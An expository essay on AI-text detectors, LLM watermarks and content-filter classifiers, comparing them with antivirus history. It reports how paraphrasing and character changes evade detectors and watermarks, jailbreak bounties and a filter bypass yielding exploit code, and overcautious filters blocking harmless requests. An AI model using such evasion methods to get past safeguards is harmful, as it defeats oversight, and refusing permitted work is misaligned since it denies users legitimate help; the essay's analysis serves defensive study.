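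Human editing also changes detector scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) used 13 detectors to score 135,389 documents by non-native writers before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores and others gave them higher ones, but the shift was large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13. It no longer seems safe to say that all detectors penalize non-native writers, or that all favor them.

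### When human text changes too

Most robustness tests alter AI text and then compare it with untouched human text. Shill and Nandi point out that human text also passes through grammar checkers, file converters and websites that change its characters. They made the same alterations to both kinds of text and set each detector's cutoff to flag 1% of unaltered human documents.

Some alterations invisible to readers made certain detectors flag nearly all of the human documents, and in one collection all of them. The usual test, which alters only the AI text, would not have revealed this. In that test, one simple statistical detector appeared to improve from an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.996, because the alteration made AI text look more like AI. It had the same effect on human text, and when both were altered the AUROC was 0.58, not much better than guessing. Across nine detectors and two collections,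 none of the apparent improvements held up when the human text was altered too.

Invisible changes are easy to counter, and cleaning up the characters before scoring brought the detectors back to about their normal performance. No cleaning step can restore the original words once the wording has changed. Replacing about a fifth of the words cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. It made much less difference to the two trained classifiers, but they had caught only about a quarter of the AI text to begin with. Shill and Nandi tested open research tools, not Pangram or GPTZero, so the worst figures don't apply to the commercial products.

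### Mathematics, other languages and short texts

Pangram does poorly at detecting AI-written mathematical proofs. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed proofs from papers written before ChatGPT and had leading models write replacements. Pangram 4 flagged 36% of the AI proofs when given the papers' typesetting code, and 32% when given only text extracted from the finished pages.

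Huang and colleagues found that a model's habits are detectable even in mathematical proofs, which may leave a writer few choices. With its cutoff adjusted to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, Pangram caught 87.5% of the AI-written proofs in typesetting code and 65.6% in extracted text. A detector they trained on pictures of the pages caught 92% at the same false positive rate, and more than 80% even of proofs that were mostly formulas. Pangram's developers had not tuned it for mathematics and had left mathematical prompts out of their own evaluation.

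Detectors can also miss more AI text in languages other than English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in a multilingual test set that excluded English, well below its English results but about twice the rate of the open detector the study mainly used.

Short texts are harder to classify simply because they contain less evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues found that giving a detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. But checking more texts from each person can also increase the chance of falsely flagging someone. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, false positives were very rare per essay but more common per applicant, because each applicant had submitted several essays.

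### The four conditions applied to text

In most everyday uses, AI text meets the first condition from the virus record, which is that the surface can change without affecting the function. A writer can change nearly every word of an essay and earn the same grade. AI text meets the condition less well where exact figures or quotations matter.

Changing the text also takes little effort. Ren and colleagues' three rounds show that evading a detector is easier than updating it, because the evader needs only one version that passes, while the developer has to retrain without flagging more human writers. Pangram won't accept more false positives to lower its miss rate, which is surely the right policy, but it makes evasion easier.

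As for trying the detector first, an average document in Desai and colleagues' collection costs about 38 cents to check with Pangram. General models make secrecy harder still. The model that judges an essay is on sale to the student who submits it, and its written explanation lists the features that gave the essay away. Indicator's reporter needed only a few days to find a weakness in Pangram and build a set of 588 AI texts around it, 86% of which passed as human. (The reporter nevertheless came away fairly impressed with how Pangram held up in the rest of the audit.)

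Text differs most from viruses on the fourth condition, because an essay has no later behavior that would expose it as AI-written. The nearest substitute is the similarity among many people's AI texts, which a company can use if it sees all of them.

The best AI-text detectors are far better than they were in 2023, although by these conditions they should have failed as virus signatures did. I think the main reason is that many people who use a language model leave its text unedited. The analogy with viruses is weak here, because every author of a polymorphic virus wanted to escape detection. The leading detectors catch at least 97% of unedited AI text once their developers have updated them for the latest models.

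### What the tests leave open about future evaders

A test can include only the evasion methods its designers know about. Epoch AI tested one method, and Karr and colleagues tested one humanizer. Pangram's figure of 98.83% covers 13 common humanizers, which a company can buy and train on. It doesn't cover private tools or models trained from the start to write differently. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pangram flagged only 3% of text from models trained to match particular authors' styles.

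Human writing will change as well. Ren and colleagues trained small detectors on abstracts from 2010 and tested them on later ones. The share of human sentences that a fixed detector correctly identified as human fell from 85.9% to 73.4% by 2020, with no language model involved. Large commercial detectors seem less affected so far. But they too depend on human writing from before 2022, which gets older every year, and it is hard to verify that newer writing is human without paying people to produce it under supervision.

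Brad Templeton, commenting under Schneier's post in 2023, argued that a student has to evade today's detector and every later one that somebody might run on the same essay. Ren and colleagues' results give this some support, because detectors trained afterward could separate the evasive text from human text almost perfectly. Later detectors matter more for essays than better scanners did for a virus that got through in 1991, because the essay stays on file, while the virus had already done its damage by the time scanners improved.

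## Controlled tests of watermarks

A developer that wants to recognize its own model's text later can add a watermark as the model writes, rather than rely on the model's usual writing patterns. In most tests, a matching detector finds nearly all unedited watermarked text with few false positives. Thorough paraphrasing removes most watermarks that depend on word choice. Several designs from 2026 are meant to survive it by putting the watermark in the meaning of sentences.

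### Counting green words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, favoring the higher scores. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, tilt this choice as follows:

1. A program combines a secret key with the previous token to start a random number generator.
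2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
3. The program raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, and the model then picks its next token as usual.

The extra score makes a green word more likely when several words would fit about equally well, but when one word is nearly certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model writes it whether or not it is green.

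The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to work out the color of each word, counts the green ones and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Here T is the number of words checked, g is the number of those that are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. A person writing without the key should use about γT green words by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, the usual size of its chance variation, so z measures how many standard deviations g is above γT.

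Suppose a text has 200 words and γ is 0.25. Ordinary writing would contain about 50 green words, give or take six. A watermarked text with 110 green words has a z of about 9.8, which chance would almost never produce. If heavy editing leaves only 65 green words, z drops to about 2.4, below Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of 4, so the detector reports no watermark. Some evidence remains, though, and a text three times as long with the same share of green words would have a z of about 4.2, enough to be detected.

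In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. In most of the passages they missed, the model was reproducing memorized text almost verbatim, which left few word choices that could carry the watermark.

A threshold of 4 should flag about three human texts in 100,000, but *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z test produces more false positives than the formula predicts. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the full name gains a green word each time. Counting each pair of words only once solves this.

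### SynthID-Text and the Gemini trial

Favoring green words changes how often the model uses them, which can make its writing worse. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, instead changes the source of the random numbers the model uses to choose words. Google DeepMind developed it for Gemini, and Claude's watermark is a version of it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and the model would normally use a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, the key and the preceding few words determine the choice.

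The choice works like a knockout tournament. In a version with three rounds, the program draws eight candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. The key and the last four tokens determine three scoring rules, each of which gives every word a 0 or a 1. The program compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one in each pair that scores higher under the first rule, breaking ties at random. The second rule reduces the remaining four candidates to two, and the third picks the winner, which becomes the next word. A detector with the key recalculates the scores, which average about one half in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

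Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. The rules favor no word in the long run, so averaged over many different contexts, each word keeps the probability the model gave it.

Google tested the method on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. It served watermarked answers to some users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for ordinary answers. According to Anthropic, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that a company can watermark text on a large scale without users noticing. The trial measured quality, though, so it provides little evidence about whether the watermark survives editing.

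SynthID-Text also needs places where more than one word would work. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, which leaves fewer such places. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark is weaker in short texts, factual passages and computer code. For example, only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

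### Why a watermark is not a virus signature

Antivirus analysts had to find a virus's signature in a captured copy, but a model's owner adds the watermark before anyone else sees the text. A new model's text can therefore carry a watermark from the first day, whereas the detector Pangram took about ten weeks to catch up with GPT 5.4.

Virus writers could buy the scanners and read published search patterns, but a company can keep its watermark key secret and limit who uses the detector. An evader then has no easy way to check whether a rewrite has removed the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview of its detector for regulators, news media, researchers, schools and certain other organizations. The company plans to widen access, which would help more teachers and editors but also let more evaders test their text.

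A watermark key can be used to detect only text that was marked with that key. Anthropic can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text, but if it finds no mark, the author could be a person or another company's model. Checking for AI text in general would require many companies' detectors, and their false positives would add up. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, generated documents with 100 different keys and checked each document against all of them. The right key detected 99.5% of its documents, and a wrong key flagged about 1.1%, close to the 1% false positive rate they had chosen. If 20 companies each ran a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and the errors were independent, a human-written text would have about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. Stricter cutoffs would prevent this but miss more edited text.

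Openly released models are a larger gap, because people who run a model themselves control how it picks words and can leave out the watermarking step. Some researchers try to train the mark into the model. Gumma and colleagues cite a 2025 design, PRO, that aims to preserve such a mark when users train the model further or merge it with another. But anyone who wants to remove the mark can work on the whole model in private for as long as they like, or use a model that never had one. Watermarks are therefore most useful for text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin, or who need a particular company's model.

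### When the mark points to the wrong author

If a watermark survives editing, text can be attributed to a model even when it includes words the model never wrote. In the 200-word example, replacing one word affects the color of at most two words, the new one and the one after it. At worst, the z score would fall from 9.8 to about 9.5. If the edit changed "safe" to "unsafe", the advice would be reversed, but the text would still carry the company's watermark.

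*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting two marks in the same text. One depends only on the previous token, so an edit damages it only locally. The other depends on all the text so far, so a single edit disrupts the mark in everything after it. If the detector finds the first mark but not the second, someone has probably altered the text. In the paper's tests, the detection rate for tampering was over 66 percentage points higher with this method than with the best single mark. An edit in the last sentence would presumably be harder to catch, because little text follows it.

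Watermarks can also mislead in ordinary use. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that public relations staff who have Claude tidy or translate a press release could end up with an AI mark on their own work. Anthropic says light proofreading usually adds too few of Claude's words for the mark to register. But a translation carries the mark, because Claude chooses every word. The detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

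Some false attributions come from flaws in the detector. Gumma and colleagues found that an earlier watermark, SimMark, seemed to become easier to detect as they mixed more unrelated human sentences into the marked text. When they did the same to documents with no watermark, the average score rose from 0.22 to 12.39. Shill and Nandi had found a similar problem in AI-text detectors, which also appeared to improve until the human text was altered too.

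### Paraphrasing once and eight times

*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026) measured how repeated paraphrasing affects a green-list watermark. Language models rewrote 1,500-token passages up to eight times. At a false positive rate of 1%, the standard z test detected 42% of the watermarked passages after one rewrite and 24% after eight.

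A rewrite damages the mark unevenly. Some stretches keep many green words, but the z test combines them with stretches that have lost theirs. Mansouri and colleagues built a detector that examines 50 tokens at a time and looks for remaining clusters of green words. It also paraphrases the suspect text again to check whether the local scores hold steady, as they should if a real mark is there. This detector caught 84% of watermarked texts after one rewrite and 64% after eight. Because only the detector changes, a company could use it on watermarked text it has already released.

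How well a watermark can be detected after paraphrasing depends on which model does the rewriting. After one rewrite, the AUROC was 0.96 with one paraphrasing model and 0.84 with another. Paraphrasers trained specifically to defeat watermarks are a more serious threat. Mansouri and colleagues cite an experiment in which such paraphrasers evaded detection more than 96% of the time. Against that attack, their own detector had an AUROC above 0.80, while the z test did little better than guessing. They did not test a paraphraser trained against their own detector.

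Repeated rewriting also changes the meaning of the text. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, similarity to the original stayed at 0.85 or higher through the third rewrite but fell to 0.68 by the eighth. Someone who needs to preserve the content has reason to stop early, but the first rewrite already hides most of the text from the standard test.

### Marks carried by meaning

Meaning-based watermarks work on whole sentences. The model drafts multiple candidates for the next sentence, often 64, and another program turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A secret key determines which meanings count as marked, and the watermarking program picks a draft whose meaning is marked. If someone rewords the sentence, its numbers should change only a little, so the mark has a good chance of surviving.

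Many earlier watermarks used each sentence to determine which meanings would count as marked in the next one. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design is fragile because paraphrasing can change where sentences begin and end. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased 500 texts, it usually changed the number of sentences by splitting or merging some. The detector then lacked the context it needed to check neighboring sentences, even those whose meaning had not changed. Its method instead gives each sentence a section of one long secret code. The detector tries joining and splitting sentences to recover the original arrangement, then looks for the best match with the code.

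*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also makes the mark independent of a sentence's position, so reordering sentences doesn't destroy it. SemField, the design by Gumma and colleagues, adds up the numbers for all the sentences, so their order doesn't matter, and checks whether the total points in a secret direction.

The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. Each row comes from the designers' own tests, and the last two columns give the rates for word-based watermarks after the same rewriting.

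| Design | Unedited | After a full rewrite | Green list after a rewrite | SynthID-Text after a rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AliMark | 99–100% | 29–60% | under 1% | 0–6% |
| SAMark | 94–99% | 73–90% | 27–46% | 10–25% |
| SemField | 97–100% | 69–76% | 4–11% | 8–11% |

The SemField row covers two of the three models tested. On the third, its two versions caught 66% and 68% after a full rewrite.

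Meaning-based marks clearly survive paraphrasing better, but the rows are not comparable. Detection of the green-list mark ranged from under 1% to 46% depending on the text, the model and the paraphraser. Designs also tend to do best in their own developers' tests. When Gumma and colleagues tested SAMark, it caught 60% to 67% of fully rewritten texts, compared with the 73% to 90% its developers reported. They then fixed the cutoff in advance, as a real detector would have to, using 10,000 separate human documents, and SAMark's rate fell to between 44% and 47%. The better version of SemField caught 69% to 78% under the same conditions.

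These experiments used fairly small models and English text, mainly from news and books. The paraphrasers had no access to the key or the detector, so the results don't show what happens when an evader can keep trying until a text passes.

The marks also take a lot of computation to produce. Huo and colleagues report that SAMark generates about 47 tokens for each one it keeps, while SynthID-Text generates no extra tokens. Generating fewer drafts reduces the computation but makes the mark harder to detect. In a smaller test, SemField's average detection rate across unedited and rewritten text fell from 90% with 64 drafts per sentence to 4% with two.

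### Is meaning the invariant?

Huo and colleagues call a sentence's meaning the only reliable invariant under paraphrasing. Generic decryption used similar reasoning, but a virus's constant body had to reappear byte for byte or the virus would not run. A paraphrase keeps the meaning only approximately, and a small shift can remove the mark from some sentences. A user who only needs an answer of the same quality, as in the proof that strong watermarks are impossible, can change the meaning too.

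Marking meaning also gives the key some influence over what the model says. Choosing "grey" instead of "overcast" is harmless, but when the key chooses between two draft sentences, they may make different claims, and only one may be true. SAMark's developers had a language model compare the quality of marked and unmarked text, and the results were mixed. Gumma and colleagues leave correctness, mathematics and code for future work. A question with one right answer may leave almost no choice of meaning in which to place a mark.

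Another approach looks for traces inside the model. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, recorded models' internal activity as they read news summaries of one or two sentences. A simple classifier could then tell a model's own summaries from journalists' summaries with an AUROC of about 0.99, even without the original request. They also added a deliberate signature by altering the model's internal activity slightly as it wrote. This signature survived paraphrasing better than a green-list mark, but checking for it requires access to the model's internals, and paraphrased human text sometimes passed for the model's own. The trace lies deeper than word choice, but a text can serve its purpose without it, so it isn't an invariant either.

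### Records kept outside the text

A company can also detect its model's text without marking it, by storing every output and comparing suspect texts with the stored copies. This method is called retrieval. An essay that closely matches an output from last week probably came from the model. Retrieval is the closest counterpart to a database of virus signatures, except that the company collects each sample when the model produces it instead of having to capture it later.

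Retrieval doesn't rely on a mark that a paraphraser could remove, and a search that compares meaning can find a reworded copy of a stored output. Krishna and colleagues built a paraphraser that fooled AI-text detectors in 2023, and they called retrieval an effective defense in the title of the same paper. A rewrite that changes the content enough would still avoid a match.

Dathathri and colleagues object that retrieval requires scale and coordination and raises privacy concerns, because a company has to store and search all its users' exchanges with the model. Retrieval also can't cover models that people run on their own computers, unless they choose to send in their records. It can falsely attribute text to a model, too. If a student has a model proofread an essay, the company's records will contain nearly identical text even though the student wrote the essay. Short, common answers may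 also match by coincidence.

Images and audio can carry watermarks hidden in the picture or sound itself. According to Feng and colleagues, image researchers paired a durable mark with a fragile one before the method was used on text. Anthropic instead attaches a signed note to the image files Claude produces, stating that Claude made or processed the file. The signature protects the note against forgery, but taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can remove the note.

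## Controlled tests of content filters

Watermarks and stored records can show that a model wrote something dangerous, but only after someone has the text. A content filter has to stop the answer before the user can read it.

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Suppose a teacher sets up a quiz assistant that must not give away the capital of France, and blocks every answer that contains "Paris". The assistant can still write "the city with the Eiffel Tower", and the filter also blocks a harmless note about plaster of Paris. Adding "Eiffel Tower" to the list catches that description but blocks a few more harmless answers. A trained classifier learns from many examples of answers that do and don't reveal the capital, so it has a good chance of catching a new description and allowing the note about plaster. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a similar example,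 in which a filter should allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that announcement, describes a system with an input classifier that checks the user's request and an output classifier that checks the model's answer. Both are trained on examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules that lists harmful content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and harmless content, such as high-school chemistry. A language model writes example requests and answers of each kind. The developers then translate and reword these, and recast some in the style of known jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to give answers its safeguards should block). After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it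 cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a limit.

In the first test, a bounty program, about 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000. The organizers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly every question in a field. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Over an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody got all ten answers with one technique. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading rather than in the filter.

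The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. A later version that covered only chemical weapons was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, while the same model without it blocked 14%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. Its narrow subject accounts for some of the drop in refusals. With rules as broad as the prototype's, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

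In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood their attacks for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four people had gotten answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because they learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do in normal operation.

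### Reading the whole exchange, then the model

Classifiers that judge requests and answers separately can miss information that only the two together reveal. For example, "The third one" is harmless by itself, but it identifies the capital of France if the request listed four cities and asked which was the capital. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found fewer serious bypasses per attempt, but the change increased computation by half.

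Running a cheaper classifier first saves money, because only the exchanges it flags as suspicious go to the stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing, but the user never notices it.

The final version uses a probe as its first stage. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, its internal activity. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability of harm:

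p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the internal activity, w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed a, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had found that such a probe performs about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. In training, the newer system averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so one alarming word can't trigger it as it would trigger a word list. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores with nearly equal weight.

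The table compares four designs. A serious bypass is one that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
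| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious bypasses are so small. If the final design were no better than the one in the row above it, 198,000 attempts would still produce one serious bypass or none about half the time.

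Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for this comparison, and their version refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop came before the probe was added. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

### How far the emulator comparison goes

Generic decryption let a virus decrypt itself and then examined the result. Similarly, a model must work out what a disguised request means in order to carry it out, and a probe reads the model's internal activity while this happens. Ball and colleagues' proof about weak filters therefore doesn't cover probes.

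Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal activity much harder to manipulate than its final answer. The published evidence for this is indirect. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testing, the probe did nearly as well as a small separate classifier, but nobody had adapted the attempts in them to the probe. The 1,736 hours of live testing covered the probe and classifier together.

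Disguise also impairs a language model, whereas an encrypted virus did everything the plain one did. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two jailbreak techniques, its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse help. The difference between the two techniques is some cause for concern, because it suggests that others may reduce the model's performance even less.

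The comparison is weaker for what the defender finds. An emulator exposed a string of bytes found in a known virus and almost nothing else. A probe finds a statistical resemblance to harmful examples, and Cunningham and colleagues note that theirs flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Even a perfect reading of the model's understanding would not always be enough, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask the same question and need the same answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic's solution is to check the person as well, through programs that give vetted scientists looser filters.

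The comparison fails altogether when someone combines harmless answers elsewhere. Suppose a user asks the quiz assistant for a list of European capitals and, in another conversation, a list of large French cities. Only Paris is on both lists. The assistant never has to work out the forbidden answer, so its internal activity contains nothing for a probe to detect. An emulator likewise could not have detected a virus that assembled itself on another computer.

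A company can look for patterns across conversations if it stores them. In June 2026, Anthropic began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Business customers disliked this, and in September the company said that eligible ones could use the newer Claude Fable 5.1 without storage until Anthropic had a system that keeps the data under the customer's control. Anthropic also can't see what a user asks a competitor's model.

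### Passing requests to a weaker model

A wrongful flag does less harm if the user still gets an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user so. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable to 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and these filters covered most of biology and chemistry, not just weapons.

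Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material from the margin.

Users soon found that the margin was wide enough to catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model the day after launch, though it soon stopped doing so. The trade publication it-daily reported that words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in programming files could set off the filter. Both words are common in code, and "unsafe" is a keyword in Rust. A classifier of meaning can evidently behave much like a word list when its owner sets it cautiously enough. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several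 independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus.

The filters also failed to stop Amazon researchers from getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It considers the bypass minor, but it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

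Anthropic's repair took less than three weeks, while Pangram needed about ten weeks to catch up with GPT 5.4. But Anthropic had a report describing the exact technique, while Pangram had to deal with everything a new model might write.

Later changes undid much of the overblocking. In August, more detailed rules reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. With Fable 5.1 in September, cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less often, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of that reduction came from a decision to let the model look for vulnerabilities, which the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do in June. The model is still not allowed to write exploits. The published figures don't separate the effect of the rule change from any improvement in the classifier.

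### How much a thousand hours is worth

Developers usually support claims about a filter with hours of red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. The results depend heavily on who the testers are. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the two-classifier design in Cunningham and colleagues' table and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the program found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote. Participants in Fable 5's bounty program also found none in over 1,000 hours, while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular defense have broken many published defenses, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported breaking even the best-defended systems.

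The 1,736 hours are also less testing than they sound. If discoveries came at random, finding nothing in that time would suggest that testers of that kind need more than about 580 hours on average to make one, and ten people working full time put in 580 hours in a week and a half. Bounty participants get paid as soon as the answers they get are half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they have little reason to look for anything better.

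The number of hours needed to break a model is more informative when the same skilled team attacks successive models. Davies (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable. Davies credits the gains to investment in safeguards, not to more intelligent models, and found openly released models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

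Seven hours isn't long if whoever finds a jailbreak can share it, as Dark Avenger shared the Mutation Engine, because the next person to use it may need only minutes. But each attempt against a filter runs on the company's servers and may leave a record, whereas a virus writer could test a scanner at home without anyone knowing. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Seven hours of conspicuous failed attempts may therefore be quite useful if someone is watching the account.

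FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead measures strength by how much a successful attack would cost. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a technique that worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found no such technique for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, less than $300 per model was enough. FAR.AI calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since it held back some attacks and assumed an attacker with little skill.

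Differences in how well models are guarded matter more than differences between virus scanners did. A good scanner protected the computer it ran on, even if other computers had bad ones. But someone who wants dangerous instructions can try every model on the market and needs only one that is capable enough and badly guarded.

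## Detectors and watermarks in public use

OpenAI released a free AI-text detector on January 31, 2023, and withdrew it on July 20 because of its low accuracy. At launch, the company reported that the detector caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, and it warned people not to rely mainly on the tool when making decisions. At those rates, in a class where AI wrote 20 of 100 essays, the detector would have flagged about five of the AI essays and seven of the human ones. Many institutions formed their opinion of detectors that year, and a study from the same months still influences them.

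### Where the 61% figure comes from

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but very few of the American ones. Eighteen of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

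Liang and colleagues traced the errors to low perplexity, since people writing in a second language tend to use common, predictable words. When ChatGPT reworded the essays with a richer vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to about 12%. A student who wrote an essay without AI could therefore reduce the risk of being accused of using it by having ChatGPT reword the essay.

People still cite the 61% figure without its date. Goldbach (2026), for example, includes it in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* among the evidence that detectors fail, citing a British think tank without naming the researchers. The figure describes seven products as they were in early 2023, so it is weak evidence about the detectors on sale in late 2026. The worry behind it is still reasonable, because a detector with a very low average error rate can have a much higher one for a small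 group of writers. But the only way to know whether a current detector has this fault is to test it.

### Universities that switched detectors off

In April 2023 Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector with a claimed false positive rate below 1%. Vanderbilt University disabled it that August. The university had sent Turnitin 75,000 papers in 2022, and calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. It also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector classified papers.

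The best detectors have since achieved a false positive rate of about 0.01% on English documents. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag seven or eight of the same 75,000 papers. Some universities have rejected detectors anyway. Goldbach reports that Indiana University's Kelley School of Business does not approve them for use and calls them "highly unreliable". That description fits the detectors of 2023 much better than the leading ones of 2026, at least for unedited text.

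A better argument against detectors is that they give an accused student no evidence to examine. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism checkers, points out that a copied paragraph has a source and a date, so a university can lay the two texts side by side at a hearing. Anyone could check a long virus signature in the same way, by comparing the bytes. A detector's score comes with no second text to compare, so if the student denies the charge, a committee has to decide how far to trust a product.

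In November 2026, England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE published research on the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. According to Goldbach, the research concluded that students could often use AI in ways "that cannot be reliably detected." These are opinions, not measurements of any detector, but they matter for adoption because a university is unlikely to base misconduct cases on a tool its staff distrust.

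### Prizes, publishers and conferences

Publishers have more to lose than teachers when AI-generated text goes undetected, because they put their name and money behind what they publish. In 2026 Hachette canceled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. In October the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* describes the case and notes that nobody had reached a conclusive finding by the time the study appeared.

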